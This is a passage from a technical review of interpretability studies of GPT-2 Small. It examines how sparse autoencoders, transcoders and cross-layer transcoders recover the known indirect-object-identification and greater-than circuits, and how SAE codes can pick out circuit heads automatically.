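With 12 heads, an even split would give each head a share of about 8%, so the shares should be compared with that figure. A head can dominate the direction even if its share is well below half. If one head's slice of a unit-length direction has length 0.9 and the other 11 slices are the same length as each other, that head's share is only 38%, although it accounts for 81% of the direction's squared length.

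These shares depend only on the weights and are the same for every prompt. Direct feature attribution, the second method, divides up a feature's activation on one particular token. Before the ReLU, and leaving out constants, the activation of feature $i$ is a sum over heads $k$, and each head's output $z_k$ is a sum over the positions $t$ it attends to:

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_k w_{i,k}^{\top} z_k, \qquad z_k = \sum_t A_{k,t}\, v_{k,t}$$

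Here $w_{i,k}$ is the part of the SAE's encoder applied to head $k$'s output, $A_{k,t}$ is the head's attention weight on position $t$, and $v_{k,t}$ is the value vector there. Substituting the second sum into the first gives one term for each head and source word. For example, if a head places 0.7 of its attention on "and", where $w^{\top}v$ is 4, and 0.3 on "John", where it is 0.5, the head contributes 2.95 to the feature, and 2.8 of this comes from "and". The method takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what a head copied and from where, but not why the head attended there.

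Kissane and colleagues tried the method on a two-layer model. They examined a feature that is active when induction predicts "board" as the next token. Over 10 million tokens, one induction head explained 94% of the variance in the feature's activation, mostly by copying from earlier occurrences of "board". Another feature, active in questions that begin with "Which", drew on three heads that each explained more than 10% of the variance. It is not obvious where such a feature would fit in a circuit diagram that gives each head one role.

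### Three features at the second "John"

Before looking for features, Kissane and colleagues checked whether their SAEs preserved the information needed for the IOI task. They replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with its reconstruction. The logit difference stayed about the same in layers 1 to 6 but dropped noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose in the last layers, but they concluded that the reconstructions there were probably damaging the model rather than improving it, because the KL divergence was also relatively high. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens have moved. They suspect that the late SAEs lack features for the negative name movers. This would explain the rise, since those heads normally lower the logit of the right answer.

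They also replaced several layers at once, grouped by the classes of heads in the known circuit. The layers with the induction heads (5 and 6) and those with the previous token heads (2 and 4) passed this test too, but the layers with the S-inhibition heads and the name movers did not. The SAEs were therefore good enough to study the position signal in the layers where it originates.

They then removed the layer 5 features one by one at the second "John". For a feature with activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, this means changing the attention output $z$ to

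$$z' = z - f_i(z)\, d_i$$

and recording the new logit difference. The error term stays in place, so any change is due to the feature alone. This is the experiment that narrowed hundreds of features down to three. Removing the error term instead had only a minor effect. When Kissane and colleagues removed features only from the values of the S-inhibition heads, the same three stood out. This agrees with the known circuit, in which the induction heads act through those values.

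In the text where each is most active, all three features respond to repeated tokens. Two appear to respond when the token's earlier occurrence came before "and", and the third when it came after. By the slice measure, all three belong mainly to induction head 5.5, so a single head with one attention pattern writes different features for the two name orders.

Layers 3 and 6 gave similar results. In those layers, Kissane and colleagues selected the features whose removal did the most damage, without searching for any connection to "and". These features also depended on "and".

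| Layer | Known heads in the layer | Features for a token that stood before "and" | Features for a token that stood after "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | duplicate token head 3.0 | none reported | one, which also responds to "or" |
| 5 | induction heads 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 | two | one |
| 6 | induction head 6.9 | two | none reported |

The paper labels the layer 3 feature as marking a token "previously followed by" the conjunction. But the conjunction comes first in the printed examples, such as "and Flores", "and Tom" and "or satellite", so the label is probably a mistake. The examples also show that the feature isn't specific to names. The consecutive entity feature of Ge and colleagues, which marks the second member of an "A and B" pair, came from another set of dictionaries.

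### Two tests without a dictionary

The features suggested that the position signal consists only of whether the repeated name came before or after "and". If so, changing "and" should do a lot of harm, while changing everything else about a prompt should do little.

Both tests use activation patching and no SAE. Kissane and colleagues ran the model on a normal IOI prompt and overwrote the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from an altered prompt. They measured the result on a scale where 100% is the intact model and 0% is the model with these outputs set to zero:

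$$\text{recovered} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{zero}}}{LD_{\text{intact}} - LD_{\text{zero}}}$$

where $LD$ is the average logit difference.

For the first test, they replaced every name in the prompt with a random one, added a filler sentence such as "It was a nice day" at the start, and inserted more filler between the two occurrences of the repeated name. Only the repeated name's relation to "and" was meant to stay the same. The model kept 93% of the logit difference, so the signal in these layers hardly depends on which name is repeated, on its absolute position, or on the distance between its two occurrences. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the signal depended on distance. Their own test could not have exposed the error because it only lengthened the opening of the sentence, which left the distance unchanged.

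However, the first test does not rule out a signal that means "this was the first name" or "this was the second name", because the altered prompts also keep the order of the names. This was a natural reading of the signal before SAEs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the main signal as an instruction not to attend to the name in first or second position.

The second test addresses this by changing only "and" to "alongside". The names and their order stay the same, and if order were all that mattered, the logit difference should have stayed near 100%. It fell to 43% instead. Kissane and colleagues repeated the test with five other replacements:

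| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| "plus" | 68% |
| "with" | 47% |
| "alongside" | 44% |
| a comma | 35% |
| "besides" | 33% |
| "including" | 29% |

The average is 42%, so "alongside", at 43.6%, was a typical choice. All six replacements do more damage than the three simultaneous changes in the first test, so an order signal that does not depend on "and" cannot be the whole explanation.

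### What the remaining 43% could be

If the position signal were only the relation to "and", one might expect a prompt without "and" to recover almost nothing. Kissane and colleagues do not explain why it recovers so much, and several explanations are possible.

The replacements may partly function like "and". "Plus" is closest to it in meaning and preserves the most, and the examples for the layer 3 feature include "or" and "&". If so, the signal depends on a class of linking words, of which "and" is the most common.

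The layers may carry some information about name order as well as the relation to "and". The second test shows that order alone is not enough, but it does not rule out that order plays a part.

The zero point of the scale is another possible cause. Setting the outputs of two layers to zero removes the position signal, but it also removes the information that the name is a repeat and whatever average output later layers rely on. The "alongside" prompts still contain a repeated name and leave all of this in place. Wang and colleagues had found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead. Suppose, for illustration, that the logit difference is 3.5 in the intact model, 0.5 after zero ablation and 1.5 after a mean ablation that removes only the position signal. A recovery of 43% then means a logit difference of 1.79. Measured from the mean-ablation baseline, that recovery would be only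 about 15%, while the 93% of the first test would become about 90%. The choice of baseline could thus account for much of the remainder while barely changing the first test.

The identity of the repeated name is a less likely candidate, even though the second test leaves the names unchanged. Wang and colleagues patched the induction and duplicate token heads with outputs from prompts that had a different repeated name in the same position. This caused less than 8% of the damage that patching the S-inhibition heads caused.

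The test may also exaggerate the importance of "and". "When John alongside Mary went to the store" is odd, and "When John including Mary went to the store" is barely English, so some of the loss may come from the awkward wording. The filler in the first test doesn't control for this, because it adds text without changing the original phrasing.

A cleaner experiment would use normal sentences that separate name order from position relative to "and". In the 15 templates, the first name always comes before "and" and the second always comes after it. In a prompt such as "With Mary watching, John and a friend went to the store. John gave a drink to", John is the second name but comes before "and".

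### A prediction instead of a matching diagram

When Ge and colleagues compared their feature circuit with the known one, they already knew which heads they hoped to find. The "and" result is better evidence for dictionary features because it was not in the known circuit. The features led to a new hypothesis about GPT-2 Small that could have been false, and the tests of it did not depend on the dictionary. A poor reconstruction or a mislabelled feature could have led to a bad hypothesis, but not produced the gap between 93% and 43%.

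However, the tests confirm only what information the two layers carry. Because both tests replaced the layers' whole attention output, they don't show that the three features are the units that carry this information. The second test also didn't strictly require a dictionary, since anyone who had thought of changing "and" could have run it in 2022. But that idea came from the SAEs, even though researchers had already studied the circuit closely by other means.

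In the same paper, Kissane and colleagues also noticed that the features of induction head 5.1 tended to be active only when at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, while those of head 5.5 needed only one. They tested this on random repeated tokens, again without the SAEs. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction predicts rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the repeated stretch grew longer than one token, while head 5.5's started at 0.7. In ordinary text, cutting a longer match down to one token reduced head 5.1's attention from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43. This fits the known IOI circuit, which includes 5.5 and not 5.1, because the match at the second "John" in an IOI prompt is usually only the name.

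### How far the result extends

The "and" result comes from one small model and one family of sentences. Kissane and colleagues chose the features because removing them mattered on those sentences, and say they looked only shallowly at what the features respond to. They acknowledge that their work often relies on subjective judgement. They credit Keith Wynroe with independently making related observations about the circuit.

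Later studies give more support for the signal's route than for its content. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses another method on 100 prompts to check the IOI circuit's connections, including those from the duplicate token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads' values. It ranks the S-inhibition heads first among the inputs to the name movers' queries and only tenth among the inputs to their keys, as expected from the known circuit. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* isolates the signals that pass between heads, but it uses the same 15 templates, in which "and" and name order always go together. It leaves the comparison with SAE features to future work.

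Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, give a reason to qualify this finding. They split the weight matrices of each S-inhibition head into 64 parts, each able to write along only one direction. They replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along one of these directions and varied its size and sign. Scaling the vector one way made name mover 9.9 attend less to the first name, and scaling it the other way made it attend less to the second. The vector came from the head's weights, not the prompt, so it contained nothing about "and" or particular names. At this stage, the signal appears to encode only whether a name comes first or second.

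This is compatible with the findings of Kissane and colleagues, who looked at an earlier stage. The model could use "and" in layers 5 and 6 to work out which name came first, and pass on only the answer. But Merullo and colleagues also found a three-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's activations that indexes the items of a list by position. In a list of three or more items with "and" only before the last, the relation to "and" cannot distinguish the first item from the second, so the model must have some other source of information about order. If that source is also active on IOI prompts, it could supply part of the 43% that survives without "and".

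## Do transcoders recover the greater-than circuit?

The greater-than task depends mainly on MLP layers, which transcoders are designed to imitate. Dunefsky and colleagues traced the task through transcoder features in GPT-2 Small in June 2024, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studied it in 2025 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Both found features that raise the scores of later years, as the MLPs in the known circuit do. Dunefsky and colleagues also found a route from the start year through head 9.1 to MLP 10. Neither study recovered the whole circuit. Dunefsky and colleagues examined only one MLP and one head in detail, and Goodfire did not test its features by intervening on them.

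### How one feature contributes to another

Take feature $i'$ of the transcoder in layer $l'$. Its activation on token $t$ is

$$\text{ReLU}\left(f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')} \cdot x_{\text{mid}}^{(l',t)} + b\right)$$

If the feature is active, the ReLU changes nothing, so the activation is a dot product plus a constant. The residual stream $x_{\text{mid}}$ is a sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so the dot product splits into one term for each of them. For the MLP in an earlier layer $l$, Dunefsky and colleagues replace the MLP's output with the transcoder's and get

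$$f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')} \cdot \text{MLP}^{(l)}(x) \;\approx\; \sum_i z^{(l,i)}(x) \left( f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')} \right)$$

Each term on the right is one earlier feature's contribution.

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions. Two earlier features, A and B, write along (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). A later feature, C, has the encoder vector (2, −0.5) and the constant −1. The dot product for A and C is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the one for B and C is −0.5. On a prompt where A's activation is 5 and B's is 3, A contributes 4 and B contributes −1.5, so C's activation is 4 − 1.5 − 1 = 1.5. On another prompt, where A's activation is 2 and B's is still 3, the sum is 1.6 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.9, so C is inactive. The connection between A and C is 0.8 on both prompts, but whether C is active also depends on the activations of A and B.

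With SAEs on either side of an MLP, a patching experiment might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt, but it wouldn't show whether a feature for English surnames would activate the same later feature on another prompt. With transcoders, a researcher can look up both connections in the weights.

The formula is approximate because of the transcoder's error and because of layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each sublayer by an amount that depends on the stream's contents. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this rescaling as multiplication by a constant, which they measure on the prompt.

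A feature can also act on a later token through an attention head. If head $h$ in layer $l$ gives the source token $s$ a share $A_{t,s}$ of its attention, that token's contribution to feature $i'$ is

$$A_{t,s} \left( \left(W_{OV}^{(l,h)}\right)^{\top} f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')} \right) \cdot x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,s)}$$

where $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies. The vector in the large brackets is the direction at the source token that activates the later feature once the head has moved it. Taking its dot product with an earlier feature's decoder vector gives the connection between the two features through that head. In the example, suppose the head turns A's direction into (0.8, 0.3). The product with C's encoder is then 1.6 − 0.15 = 1.45. If A's activation at the source token is 5 and the head gives that token 0.4 of its attention, A contributes 0.4 × 5 × 1.45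 = 2.9. Had the head given the token only 0.1, A would contribute about 0.7. The method takes the 0.4 from a run of the original model and does not explain it.

To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, compute how much each earlier feature and head contributes to it, and keep the few that contribute most. They repeat this for each feature or head they kept and merge the resulting paths into a graph.

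### Reading a feature from its weights

The same products give two ways to describe a feature without looking at text on which it is active. The first, which Dunefsky and colleagues call a de-embedding, multiplies the feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary:

$$W_E^{\top} f_{\text{enc}}^{(l,i)}$$

The result is one number per token, which measures how strongly that token's embedding would directly activate the feature. For one layer 0 feature, the tokens with the highest numbers were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

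The second, direct logit attribution, concerns the output side. It multiplies the feature's decoder vector by the unembedding vector $u_y$ of each possible next token $y$:

$$z^{(l,i)}(x) \left( f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)} \cdot u_y \right)$$

This is the feature's direct effect on the logit of $y$, excluding any effect through later layers. It is the logit lens that Hanna and colleagues used, applied to a single feature.

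Dunefsky and colleagues tested their methods on nine features of the layer 8 transcoder, guessing what each responds to before reading any of the text that activates it. They count five guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. The successes include correct guesses that one feature responds to semicolons in academic citations and that another has no clear meaning. These blind tests matter because the greater-than study was not blind. The researchers already knew from the known circuit which head and MLP to look for.

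The blind tests also showed that errors can build up when several transcoders act in sequence. For example, one feature distinguishes "He was caught" from "He caught the ball". In the original model, its activation was 19.97 on the first phrase and 0.81 on the second. When transcoders replaced all earlier MLPs, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, a much smaller difference.

### The route from the start year to MLP 10

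Dunefsky and colleagues first saw the route through head 9.1 to MLP 10 on a single prompt, and say that it corroborates the earlier analysis. But Hanna and colleagues had instead found that head 9.1 mattered to MLP 9 and to the logits directly, while MLP 10 relied heavily on the MLPs before it. The transcoder study therefore matches the known circuit more closely in its components than in the connections between them. It does not report how much of MLP 10's input came through MLPs 8 and 9, or through the other six heads.

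Dunefsky and colleagues then ran 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", one for each two-digit number. They ranked the MLP 10 features by how much their activations varied across these prompts. The highest-variance features received their strongest inputs through head 9.1 from layer 0 features whose top de-embeddings were two-digit numbers. Without any prompt, the connections in the weights also led back to two-digit numbers. This is good evidence because two-digit numbers make up only about 0.2% of the model's vocabulary of over 50,000 tokens.

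To see which start years activate an MLP 10 feature $j$, they combined these connections with the de-embeddings. They took the ten layer 0 features most strongly connected to $j$ through head 9.1 and computed

$$\text{score}_j(YY) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} c_{ij} \left( e_{YY} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(0,i)} \right), \qquad c_{ij} = \left(f_{\text{dec}}^{(0,i)}\right)^{\top} \left(W_{OV}^{(9,1)}\right)^{\top} f_{\text{enc}}^{(10,j)}$$

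where $e_{YY}$ is the embedding of the two-digit number. They compared these scores with each feature's direct effect on the logits of the 100 possible end years. For the three features with the highest variance, the two matched. Each feature has high scores for a range of start years, and it raises the logits of the years after that range and lowers those of the years before it.

This suggests a simple account of MLP 10, in which a small set of features divides up the century and each feature favours the years after its own range. The known circuit did not include this account. A single feature, like a single neuron, cannot shift the cutoff to match the start year. But each feature is active only for certain start years, so the cutoff shifts as different features become active.

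This mechanism is more like a table of ranges than a comparison of two numbers. Hanna and colleagues had raised this possibility, suggesting that the heads might deliver the start year to MLPs that upweight a memorised set of later years. They placed the model's ability somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic, partly because the model misapplies the circuit. Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", it uses the same components and still predicts years above YY.

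### Features against neurons

Dunefsky and colleagues next compared the transcoder features of MLP 10 with its neurons. They kept the $k$ features with the highest variance, for $k$ from 1 to 100, and set all the others to zero. They did the same with the neurons and measured the mean probability difference in both cases.

With fewer than 24 units kept, the features outperformed the neurons. Adding the 24th feature, number 5315 in the dictionary, sharply lowered the transcoder's score. Dunefsky and colleagues found that this feature raises the logits of all end years about equally, and suggested that this might be why it lowers the score. They plotted the scores again without it and concluded that a handful of features recovers most of the original model's performance, while matching that takes many more neurons. The full transcoder still performed worse than the original MLP.

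Their explanation for feature 5315 is incomplete. They computed the probabilities from the logits of the 100 two-digit numbers alone. Adding the same amount to all 100 logits doesn't change these probabilities, so a perfectly flat effect can't lower the score directly. Either the feature's effect is not quite flat, or it lowers the score through MLP 11 or the final layer normalisation, neither of which appears in a direct logit attribution.

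The comparison also favours the features in several ways:

- The transcoder has 24,576 features to choose from, and MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons.
- Dunefsky and colleagues ranked both by variance, whereas Hanna and colleagues had ranked neurons by the damage that patching them caused. A neuron can vary a lot without affecting the answer.
- Setting a neuron to zero also removes its average output. Most transcoder features are at zero anyway, and the transcoder has a separate constant that can supply the average.
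- They removed feature 5315 after seeing that it lowered the score, and did not search for harmful neurons in the same way.

These points make the size of the advantage uncertain, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially the same as individual neurons.

The probability difference is also a lenient measure here. For a start year of 37, a model that spread all its probability over the years from 41 to 99 would get a perfect score, although it would never predict 38, 39 or 40. Features with broad ranges could therefore score well. Hanna and colleagues also measured cutoff sharpness, the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. It was 6.0% for GPT-2 Small and 8% for their circuit. Dunefsky and colleagues did not report it, so their results don't show how precisely the features place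 the cutoff.

The scores from Dunefsky and colleagues are not directly comparable with the earlier 81.7% and 72.7% either. Hanna and colleagues used probabilities over the whole vocabulary and left out start years with no valid answer. Dunefsky and colleagues' 100 prompts include 1799, for which every two-digit end year is wrong, so even a perfect model would average 0.98.

The experiment changed only MLP 10. Hanna and colleagues found that corrupting MLP 10's direct route to the logits reduced performance by 56%, so part of the ability remains without that route. A score for a few features is therefore hard to interpret without the score for no features, the baseline that Marks and colleagues subtract in their definition of faithfulness.

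### Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder

Goodfire trained its CLT on 100 million tokens of web text. The CLT has 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in total. The best version averaged 79 active features and had a token accuracy of 59%, presumably the share of tokens for which the full replacement model's top prediction matches GPT-2's. If so, the features alone often predict a different next token than GPT-2 does, which is one reason to add the error terms back when studying a particular prompt.

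Goodfire built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Many of its features are on the token "11" and lead to the final token, as the known circuit would suggest. For each of the ten most likely next tokens, Goodfire took the 16 features with the strongest direct connection to that token's logit, which gave 160 features including duplicates. Goodfire then varied the start year over about 100 prompts and computed each feature's effect on every possible end year. A CLT feature writes a different vector to each later layer, so Goodfire summed these vectors before multiplying by the unembedding.

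Goodfire chose nine features by hand to describe in detail:

| Feature | Start years for which it has an effect | End years it raises |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | nearly all, with little difference between them | above 12, and especially above 60 |
| 407684 | nearly all, with little difference between them | above about 15 |
| 451291 | many, but not all | above 39, with small groups near 4 and 12 |
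| 461858 | 6 to 14 | about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | around 11 |
| 402486 | below 27 | the same low range |
| 399423 | odd years | even years |
| 456115 | not stated | multiples of five |
| 475549 | mainly years ending in 1 | years ending in 2 |

The first five, which Goodfire groups as greater-than features, match the known circuit most closely. Feature 425104 had the strongest connection to the logit for "18", and in ordinary text it is active on later years in passages full of dates. Feature 407684 is also active before large values in lists of prices, percentages and measurements. This fits an earlier result from Hanna and colleagues, who gave GPT-2 prompts about the price range of a luxury good and found that the greater-than circuit alone kept 88.9% of the model's performance.

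Goodfire also counts the columns in its plots of start years against end years as a similarity with the neurons of Hanna and colleagues. This is weak evidence, because any unit that writes a fixed vector produces such columns. For the same reason, it matters less that feature 425104 can raise end year 62 when the start year is 90, which Goodfire found puzzling. One of the top neurons in MLP 10 does much the same, and greater-than appears only in the neurons' combined effects. The combined effect of Goodfire's features would be a fairer test, but Goodfire does not report it.

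Feature 402486, which ranked 14th of 137 features for one of the logits, favours low years over high ones, and this looks wrong for the task. It may still be useful when the start year is 11. GPT-2 gives most of its probability to the 15 to 20 years after the start year, and a feature that suppresses later years helps to limit the length of the war. Hanna and colleagues attributed a similar role to MLP 11.

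The clearest differences are the features for even numbers, multiples of five and years ending in 2, which have no obvious counterpart in the earlier work. The even-number feature ranked sixth of 146 for the logit of "20". In ordinary text it is active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons", and Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites. That interpretation remains speculative because Goodfire reports no ablation or patching for any of the nine features. It presents finding structure without such laborious experiments as an advantage of CLTs, but the evidence for the known circuit comes from such experiments. The replication therefore shows that relevant features exist, but not that the model's answer depends on them.

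For several features, the calculated effects also did not match the text where the features are active. Feature 349410 had an effect only for the start year 11, but in ordinary text it is active before many numbers below 30. Goodfire suggests that looking at one feature alone misses its interactions with others, and that a method designed for ordinary transformers may not work for features that write to several layers.

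Some of the differences between the two transcoder studies probably come from how they selected features. Dunefsky and colleagues looked for the features that varied most across 100 start years, which favours features that respond to the start year. Goodfire selected features on the 1711 prompt alone. That method can pick up features that are always active, such as 425104, and features that matter only near 11, such as 349410. Goodfire says combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

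### Where a cross-layer feature belongs

A CLT makes it harder to tell whether a feature circuit uses the same MLPs as the known circuit. Goodfire places feature 425104 in layer 8. If it numbers features consecutively, with 49,152 per layer, one of the nine features in the table is in layer 7, four are in layer 8 and four are in layer 9. None would be in layers 10 or 11, although the known circuit includes the MLPs in both.

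This isn't necessarily a contradiction, since a CLT feature that reads the residual stream in layer 8 can contribute to the reconstructed outputs of MLPs 10 and 11. But it changes the account of how information flows, because features in layers 7 and 8 read the residual stream before head 9.1 has added to it. They can use only what earlier heads have brought to the final token, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues traced their main path through head 9.1.

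Goodfire's graph cannot show which heads matter. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Attention* that in a graph built only from CLT features, the strength of each connection is a sum over all paths through the attention heads. Two features on different tokens may therefore have a strong connection without the graph showing which head carried it. The per-layer method of Dunefsky and colleagues keeps each head as a separate step, so it is easier to compare with a circuit made of heads.

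In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a review of work on attribution graphs, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Michael Hanna, the first author of the greater-than study, co-wrote the section on replications. According to the review, the replications reproduce many of the original results and generally give sensible graphs, but the graphs have some uninterpretable parts and missing pieces.

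The review also describes how transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, meaning that they may reproduce a layer's outputs while splitting a smooth representation into many separate features. For example, other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix when they do addition, but attribution graphs showed features that work like entries in a lookup table. Goodfire's narrow features look similar, and they could be fragments of the curve along which GPT-2 orders the start years. But the model hardly needs that order for the task, so the features could also be a fair description of how it works.

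The reviewers also compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, a record of one run of a program. The graph for 1711 shows only how the model handles 1711, so a general account of greater-than requires many such graphs. Error terms are also often so prominent that important paths can't be traced. Lindsey and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.723 for one set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2. This score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input words through features, so about 28% came from error terms. They found that CLTs generally scored higher than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters.

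### Why IOI is a harder test

Both transcoder studies hold the attention weights fixed, as Ge and colleagues did. This matters much less for greater-than than for IOI. Suppose a head at the final token attends to each earlier token $s$ with weight $A_s$ and copies the vector $v_s$ from it. Between one prompt and another, the head's output changes by

$$\Delta o = \sum_s A_s\, \Delta v_s + \sum_s \Delta A_s\, v'_s$$

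where $v'_s$ is the vector on the second prompt. The first sum is the change in what the head copies, and the second is the change in where it attends. A graph with fixed attention can explain only the change in what the head copies.

The greater-than task depends on this kind of change. If the start year changes from 1737 to 1742, the heads in the known circuit still attend to its last two digits, but the number there is different. The MLPs then compute which end years are valid. Holding attention fixed leaves unexplained why the heads attend to the start year, but the comparison happens afterwards.

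One IOI prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". If Mary gives the drink instead, the correct answer changes from "Mary" to "John". The first "Mary" and the first "John" come before the changed word, and GPT-2's heads cannot attend to later tokens, so the vectors at these two tokens are the same in both prompts and $\Delta v_s$ is zero for them. A name mover head can therefore switch from copying "Mary" to copying "John" only by attending differently.

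A graph with fixed attention would trace the answer back to the first "Mary" in one case and to the first "John" in the other. It would correctly show where the name came from but omit the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers' queries. Better transcoders would not fix this, because the missing step is not in an MLP.

Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest extending transcoders to attention patterns. Jermyn and colleagues say the core remaining problem in this area is explaining why models attend where they do. They tried adding SAE features for attention outputs to CLT graphs. This showed the layer and token where the attention step took place, but not what determined the attention pattern.

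### Have newer tools been tried on IOI?

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since addressed the missing step. It explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs. Ge and colleagues had already applied the same basic idea to GPT-2 Small by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

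The research group OpenMOSS replaced the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Its method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), trains a large set of small attention heads to predict an attention layer's output. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes how each Lorsa head writes along a single direction, much like a transcoder feature, but can read from several tokens. OpenMOSS combines Lorsa with transcoders and QK tracing. An IOI graph needs the lists that QK tracing produces, which show the features at the attending and attended tokens that contribute most to an attention score.

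In April 2026, the interpretability platform Neuronpedia made these graphs available for Qwen3-1.7B. The announcement, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), shows a prompt whose answer requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. It does not mention IOI or GPT-2 Small. No published work appears to compare Lorsa and QK tracing with the known IOI circuit.

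The closest results come from other methods. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) used CLT graphs on tasks including IOI and greater-than, and traced their connections back to individual heads. It compared GPT-2 with a version further trained to make its attention sparse. Over ten graphs, the sparse version needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. This measures how simple the circuits are, but not whether they contain the known heads. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) breaks down the attention of known IOI heads, but in Pythia and with directions from the heads' own weight matrices instead of a learned dictionary.

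Running QK tracing on GPT-2 Small should show that the largest contributions to the queries of name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 come from features that the S-inhibition heads write, and that these features encode the identity or position of the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues found part of this by hand for heads 8.6 and 9.9, so a tool that missed it there would miss a connection already supported by evidence.

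## Can SAE codes pick out the known heads automatically?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (May 2024), O'Neill and Bui used an SAE only to identify which attention heads belong to a circuit, not to explain the circuit. They treated the published circuits for IOI, greater-than and docstring completion as correct answers and scored how well their method recovered the heads. It does much better than chance and takes seconds, where some older methods take hours. But it needs prompts that already isolate the task, and the best version of an older method that doesn't use a dictionary scored higher on all three tasks.

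In docstring completion, a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs takes a Python function and the start of its documentation, and predicts which argument the documentation will describe next. Heimersheim and Janiak mapped a circuit of eight heads for this task in 2023.

### From head outputs to codes

For each task, O'Neill and Bui made 250 positive prompts that require the circuit and 250 similar negative prompts that have no right answer. One positive IOI prompt is "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to". The negative version replaces the second "Elon" with "Andrej", so no name repeats. In the negative prompts for greater-than, the end year falls in an earlier century than the start year, as in "The competition lasted from the year 1523 to the year 14".

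O'Neill and Bui ran GPT-2 Small on each prompt and averaged each head's output over all tokens, which gives 144 vectors of 768 numbers per prompt. They trained one SAE, shared by all heads, to reconstruct these vectors, using only 10 prompts, or 1,440 vectors. The SAE had 200 features, far fewer than Ge and colleagues used. O'Neill and Bui chose a small dictionary because they expected compression to force the SAE to represent what distinguishes positive from negative prompts.

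For head $i$ on a given prompt, they kept only the number of the most active feature and called it the head's code:

$$c_i = \arg\max_j z_{i,j}$$

Here $z_{i,j}$ is the activation of feature $j$. If $P_i$ is the set of codes that the head receives on positive prompts and $N_i$ the set it receives on negative ones, its score is

$$u_i = \frac{|P_i \setminus N_i|}{|P_i \cup N_i|}$$

Suppose a head receives codes 4, 7 and 9 on the positive prompts and only code 4 on the negative ones. Two of its three codes, 7 and 9, occur only on positive prompts, so its score is 2/3. A head that receives code 4 on every prompt scores 0. A softmax over all heads then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and the method selects every head whose number is above a threshold $\theta$.

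Dividing by the total number of codes is optional and made little difference. Without it, the head in the example scores 2. The thresholds that O'Neill and Bui report imply that they used undivided counts. Their best threshold for IOI was $6.26 \times 10^{-16}$, almost exactly $e^{-35}$, which is what the softmax gives a head with 35 fewer unique codes than a clear leader. Division would keep the scores between 0 and 1, and the softmax could then give none of the 144 heads a value below about 0.0026.

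Counting unique codes favors heads whose output varies across prompts. A head that writes one signal on every positive prompt and another on every negative prompt separates the two sets perfectly but has a count of only 1, while a head that copies a different name each time could have dozens of unique codes. The count also ignores frequency, so a code that appears on 200 positive prompts is excluded if it appears on a single negative one.

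A second version of the method counts, for each pair of heads, the pairs of codes that occur together only on positive prompts. It keeps the half of the head pairs with the highest counts and scores each head by how many of the remaining head pairs include it. O'Neill and Bui call this edge-level identification, although the result is still a list of heads.

### Scoring against the published heads

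Each threshold gives a true positive rate, the share of published heads that the method selects, and a false positive rate, the share of other heads that it selects. Plotting one against the other for all thresholds gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen published head scores higher than a randomly chosen other head, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. IOI has 26 published heads and 118 others, which makes 3,068 pairs, so an AUC of 0.853 means that the method orders about 2,617 pairs correctly.

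Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, had already scored three methods in this way:

- Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC), their own method, works backwards from the output. It replaces one connection at a time with its value on a corrupted prompt and removes the connection for good if the output changes by less than a set amount.
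- Head importance score for pruning (HISP) uses gradients to estimate how much each head matters and keeps the highest-ranked ones.
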